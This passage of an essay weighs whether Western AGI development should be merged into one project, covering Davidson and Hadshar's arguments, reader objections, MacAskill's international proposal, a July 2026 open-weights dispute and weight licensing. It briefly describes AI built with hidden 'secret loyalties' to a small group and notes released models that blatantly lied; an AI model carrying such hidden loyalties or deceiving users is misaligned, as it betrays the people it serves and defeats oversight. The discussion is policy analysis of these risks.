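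It is unclear how merging American projects would affect the race with China. A country with a long lead can slow down at the most dangerous stage and still be ahead, so pooling American chips in one faster project might reduce racing. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to hold the US back, for example by blockading Taiwan. The merged project might also be bureaucratic and short of new ideas. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, even with a long lead.

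#### Power

The paper's main argument against a single project is that it would concentrate power. The project would control more resources than any one company does now, and no competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else might have to use much weaker ones. It would also probably be closer to the government, because a president has limited time and can supervise one project more closely than five.

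The worst outcome Davidson and Hadshar consider is a coup that leads to a permanent dictatorship. A small group inside the project might give its AI systems "secret loyalties", hidden tendencies to serve that group, which few outsiders would be able to detect. But Davidson and Hadshar note that fierce competition could also make secret loyalties easier to build, because a chief executive in a hurry has an excuse to skip internal checks.

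A government could try to limit a single project's power by letting many companies fine-tune the project's models and compete to sell them, or by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Davidson and Hadshar think such rules would limit its power less reliably than real competitors would, because the government could drop the rules later.

#### Security

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more attractive target. The merger might convince China that AGI was decisive, and provoke stronger attacks before the defences were ready. The project could also become so large that it was harder to protect. In a reply to a reader, Hadshar imagined heavy government funding turning three companies with 100 employees each into one project with 1,000, which would give a spy more people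 to bribe.

Davidson and Hadshar think that centralising frontier development in a single project would make the weights harder to steal, but that some attackers would try harder. They therefore expect it to protect the weights better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the skill to keep trying and would have a stronger motive.

#### The verdict

Their best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, though they stress how uncertain this is. They think regulation could control much of the racing between Western companies, the government could protect several projects well enough, and China would probably respond to a merger by speeding up. They also put the chance of doom from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) below 10%. Someone who thinks this risk is much higher could accept most of their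 reasoning and still prefer a single project.

The verdict seems to assume that a government could regulate five companies well but could not keep one project of its own under control. Davidson and Hadshar partly concede the problem when they say that good versions of both arrangements depend on a competent government. They answer that a project with a monopoly on AGI might become powerful enough to ignore its limits, whereas five rival companies would find that harder. This is plausible if the companies stay roughly level, but one of them could pull far ahead and leave the government with the same problem.

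### Objections and replies

Readers on LessWrong disputed nearly every step. The longest exchange began with the argument that each extra project is another chance to build an AI nobody can control. Davidson gave the usual reply that one careful developer might solve the problem or prove that it is real, and added that such a developer might also show that a company can be both careful and profitable. The critic estimated that a solution would have about a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk, convincing evidence about 30% and a good example about 20%, but doubted that a company would give valuable discoveries to its competitors.

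Davidson said he would rather have five projects, two of which had solved the problem, than one project with a 40% chance of solving it. The single project leaves a 60% chance that nobody has a safe system. Having five guarantees two safe systems but leaves three that may be unsafe, so the choice depends on whether the safe systems could contain the others. The critic thought they probably couldn't, because killing or threatening people is easier than protecting them.

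Both later became more pessimistic about competition. In 2025 the critic observed that companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that customers, including the critic, used them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed, and said other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. The US has at least three frontier developers and perhaps as many as six, so his later view gives some support to having fewer.

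#### Whether a government could secure several projects

One reader argued that several projects could never be as secure as one, because thieves would target the weakest. Another calculated, using invented numbers, that thieves would have a 50% chance of stealing from a single project but about a 70% chance of stealing from at least one of three, even if they had to divide their effort among them.

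Hadshar accepted that a single project would probably be more secure, but argued that security should be judged against the level the danger requires. She expected that the US government could provide SL4, and perhaps SL5, to between two and five projects. If so, the extra security of a single project might be too small to justify a monopoly.

She gave no detailed evidence for that number, and the essay says its authors are not security experts. SL5 is especially doubtful, because the buildings it needs take years to prepare. A government that had learned to build and staff one such site could probably build a few more. But vetted staff and inspectors would be scarce at first, so the argument is stronger for three projects than for ten.

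Another objection was that if a merger makes AI advance faster, an attacker has more reason to steal the merged project's model simply because it is better. The critic wanted to compare one project with several at the same level of capability, where the motive for theft should be equal and the single project safer. The reply was that the merger itself would alarm China, whatever the models could do. The critic found this plausible, but pointed out that a government might merge projects for safety and not to beat China. Hadshar thought that much less likely, given how many American politicians already talked about beating China.

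#### Speed and the ability to stop

John Wentworth, a reader, thought the essay had overlooked the main benefit of centralising, which was that it would greatly slow AI down. He compared it to nuclear fusion, where by his account researchers tried many designs in the 1960s, until supporters of one large type of reactor won most of the funding and progress became very slow. Others replied that fusion had lacked good enough magnets and electronics, so the example doesn't show much about centralisation.

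Davidson and Hadshar replied that a project slowed by bureaucracy would also be less competent at safety. Xavier O'Rourke made a similar point about management in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*. He argued that a single project would probably be run less well than the best of several competing companies, because progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and code. If he is right, a merger might slow AI down without making it safer.

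Hadshar accepted one objection, that a single project would be much easier to stop. Fewer people would have to agree to a pause, and its staff could investigate a warning sign without worrying that an American rival would overtake them. This is probably the best argument for centralising, though it helps only if the people in charge want to stop. Davidson and Hadshar thought that how well a government designed either arrangement mattered more than which one it chose.

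### A joint project between governments

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought note by the philosopher Will MacAskill, makes a stronger case for a single project. He tentatively thinks a coalition of democratic governments, including the US, should develop AGI together. He expects a joint project to race less and protect its weights better than regulated private companies would, but also to innovate less and concentrate power more. A monopoly would let the project slow down when it needed to, and he thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable.

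MacAskill tries to keep any one country from controlling the result. His model is Intelsat, the organisation that governments created in the 1960s to run a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) had already argued that Intelsat is a better model than the more usual ones, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mostly for business.

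The nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to do the work. The US would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions. Major decisions, including any release of a model or its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

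The project would also divide the encrypted weights among the founders, if this is technically possible, so that at least six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. Each founder would hold a piece that is useless by itself, whereas a licence like Microsoft's can give a partner a complete working copy. Half the data centres would be in the US, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. The hired companies would still need to work with the weights during training, so these protections would depend partly on the companies' staff.

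The plan would not necessarily slow AI down at first. MacAskill wants the project's training runs to be perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be, so that the project is clearly ahead. He would accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange for more control over it. That trade-off makes sense only if governments use the control.

MacAskill admits much of his proposal looks very unlikely today, but thinks it would become more realistic if political leaders came to believe AGI was close. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which includes his note, describes most of this research as unfinished work that the organisation doesn't currently plan to continue. One reader of the 2024 essay preferred the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's idea of a coalition that would coordinate the training of several AGIs at separate sites. That might keep most of the benefits of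 cooperation without relying on one project.

### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026 companies argued publicly about concentration, this time in connection with models that anyone can download. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had shocked Silicon Valley by nearly matching American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

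On July 24, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published an open letter against restrictions. Counts of the signatories differ because companies kept joining. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25, the number Fortune (2026) reported that day. PPC Land counted 77 around July 27, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on August 2. Microsoft's later copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 as of August 3. Google and OpenAI initially stayed out but signed during the first weekend. Amazon also joined, so all three large cloud partners signed, but Anthropic did not.

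The signatories argue that relying on a small number of closed models is dangerous. A fault or break-in at one provider could affect many people, outsiders may be unable to detect it, and a few companies end up controlling essential technology. Open weights let many researchers look for flaws and build safeguards, and let customers leave a provider without losing what they have built. They concede that developers cannot recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they don't think this justifies a ban.

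The comparison between open models and open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair, is only partly convincing. Most users of ordinary software want faults fixed, but a person who wants a model to help make a weapon will keep the old version, and nobody can make them update.

Dario Amodei replied in a July 27 post on Anthropic's website that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities were a public good. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the US has and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could do this with a secret model, so a ban on downloads by American businesses would not help. His second fear was misuse by attackers, who were also unlikely to be American companies that would obey such a ban.

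Amodei instead proposed stricter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to build or help defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, a capable model might let someone quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while a defence against it would take years.

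Amodei is right that the balance between attackers and defenders probably differs from field to field. The breach at Hugging Face supports the signatories' view on cybersecurity, since an open model helped when closed ones refused, but it is little evidence about biology. Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent them out, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free ones. David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said that had never been his aim.

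The letter supports having many developers and a great many organisations able to run models. Amodei would limit the number of developers near the frontier in authoritarian countries, but he does not propose reducing the number in the US. Neither discusses developers that keep their weights closed to the public but give a readable copy to a large partner, so OpenAI could sign the letter without changing its licence to Microsoft.

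### Few developers, many deployers

Licensing separates the number of developers from the number of organisations able to deploy a model alone.

| | Few can deploy alone | Many can deploy alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Few developers** | Developers control every copy, including those on hosts' machines. Easiest to secure and stop, but power is most concentrated. | Developers license readable copies or publish their weights. Few training runs, but many holders to secure and persuade. |
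| **Many developers** | Hardly possible, because an organisation that can train a model can normally run it. | Many companies train models, and some share them. The most competition and outside scrutiny, but the most racing and the hardest to stop. |

Sharing has probably added only Microsoft and Amazon to the organisations that can run a closed frontier model on their own. But further licences could move the industry to the right in the table without creating another developer.

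Licensing weights to partners keeps the benefits of having few developers train frontier models, provided the partners don't use what they learn to start frontier projects of their own. In that case, a licence adds no training runs or competitors in training, and few or no sites that training inspectors would need to visit.

Sharing weights with partners removes the benefits that depend on having few copies. Suppose five developers share nothing, and a government merges them into two. Thieves who want a frontier model then have two organisations to attack instead of five. If both developers give readable copies to the same three cloud companies, thieves have five targets again. Each model is also held by four organisations instead of one, so a developer that wants to withdraw its model needs the three cloud companies to cooperate. Five is also the top of Hadshar's range for the number of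 projects the government could secure, although she was thinking of developers, not cloud companies.

Keeping the weights encrypted and under the developers' control would preserve much more of the benefit. But customers would again depend on the two developers, which would bring back much of the problem of concentrated power.

Davidson and Hadshar's proposal for a less dangerous single project involves the same choice. The project would do only pre-training (the long first stage of training) and safety testing. It would have to share access to its near-best models with private companies, which would fine-tune and sell them. A comment beneath the essay suggests more than five such companies. They would compete on price and service, and the project would not be able to use its profits to influence politics.

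The proposal leaves open whether "access" would include the weights. If the companies used the models through the project's own servers, only the law would stop the project from cutting off a company that displeased it, so this design relies on a trustworthy government. If the companies held the weights, they would be more independent, but a thief could target any of at least six organisations, so every company would need good security.

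#### How old a shared model could be

The essay also suggests making the leading developer sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best model. Effective computing counts both chips and improvements in training methods. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, and the computing needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, effective computing grows about fourteenfold a year. A tenfold gap then equals a little over ten months of growth.

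A rule like this would limit how far ahead a leader could get without forcing it to hand over its newest model. It would also give people some time to find a model's dangers before others received a copy. But by current estimates the best open-weight models are only about four to eight months behind the leading models, so a rival could download something newer than the copy it would receive. The rule would matter mainly if a leader pulled much further ahead or good open models stopped appearing.

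#### Who gains power from a licence

Partners with readable copies have some independence from the developer. They could examine the model for secret loyalties, keep their customers' services running if the developer tried to cut them off, and compete with the developer on price if their contracts allow. A model that Microsoft can also run is harder for its developer to monopolise.

But the partners receiving these rights are among the largest companies in the world, and developers already rely on them for computing, sales and investment. A licence shifts some power from the developer to a company that may already have considerable influence over that developer. Smaller cloud companies, universities and most governments gain little unless they receive similar terms. A partner that can modify a model could also build in a secret loyalty to itself.

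Giving licences to smaller organisations would spread power more widely, but many of them would struggle to protect the weights. The companies best able to guard a readable copy are mostly already dominant.

A licence is also a weak check on a developer if it covers only released models. Hadshar worried that a project far ahead of its competitors would sell its weaker models at high prices and use the strongest ones privately to increase its lead. Its partners would then lack the models that gave it the most power. A licence that included internal models would reduce that risk, but it would also give partners the models a developer had decided were too dangerous to release.
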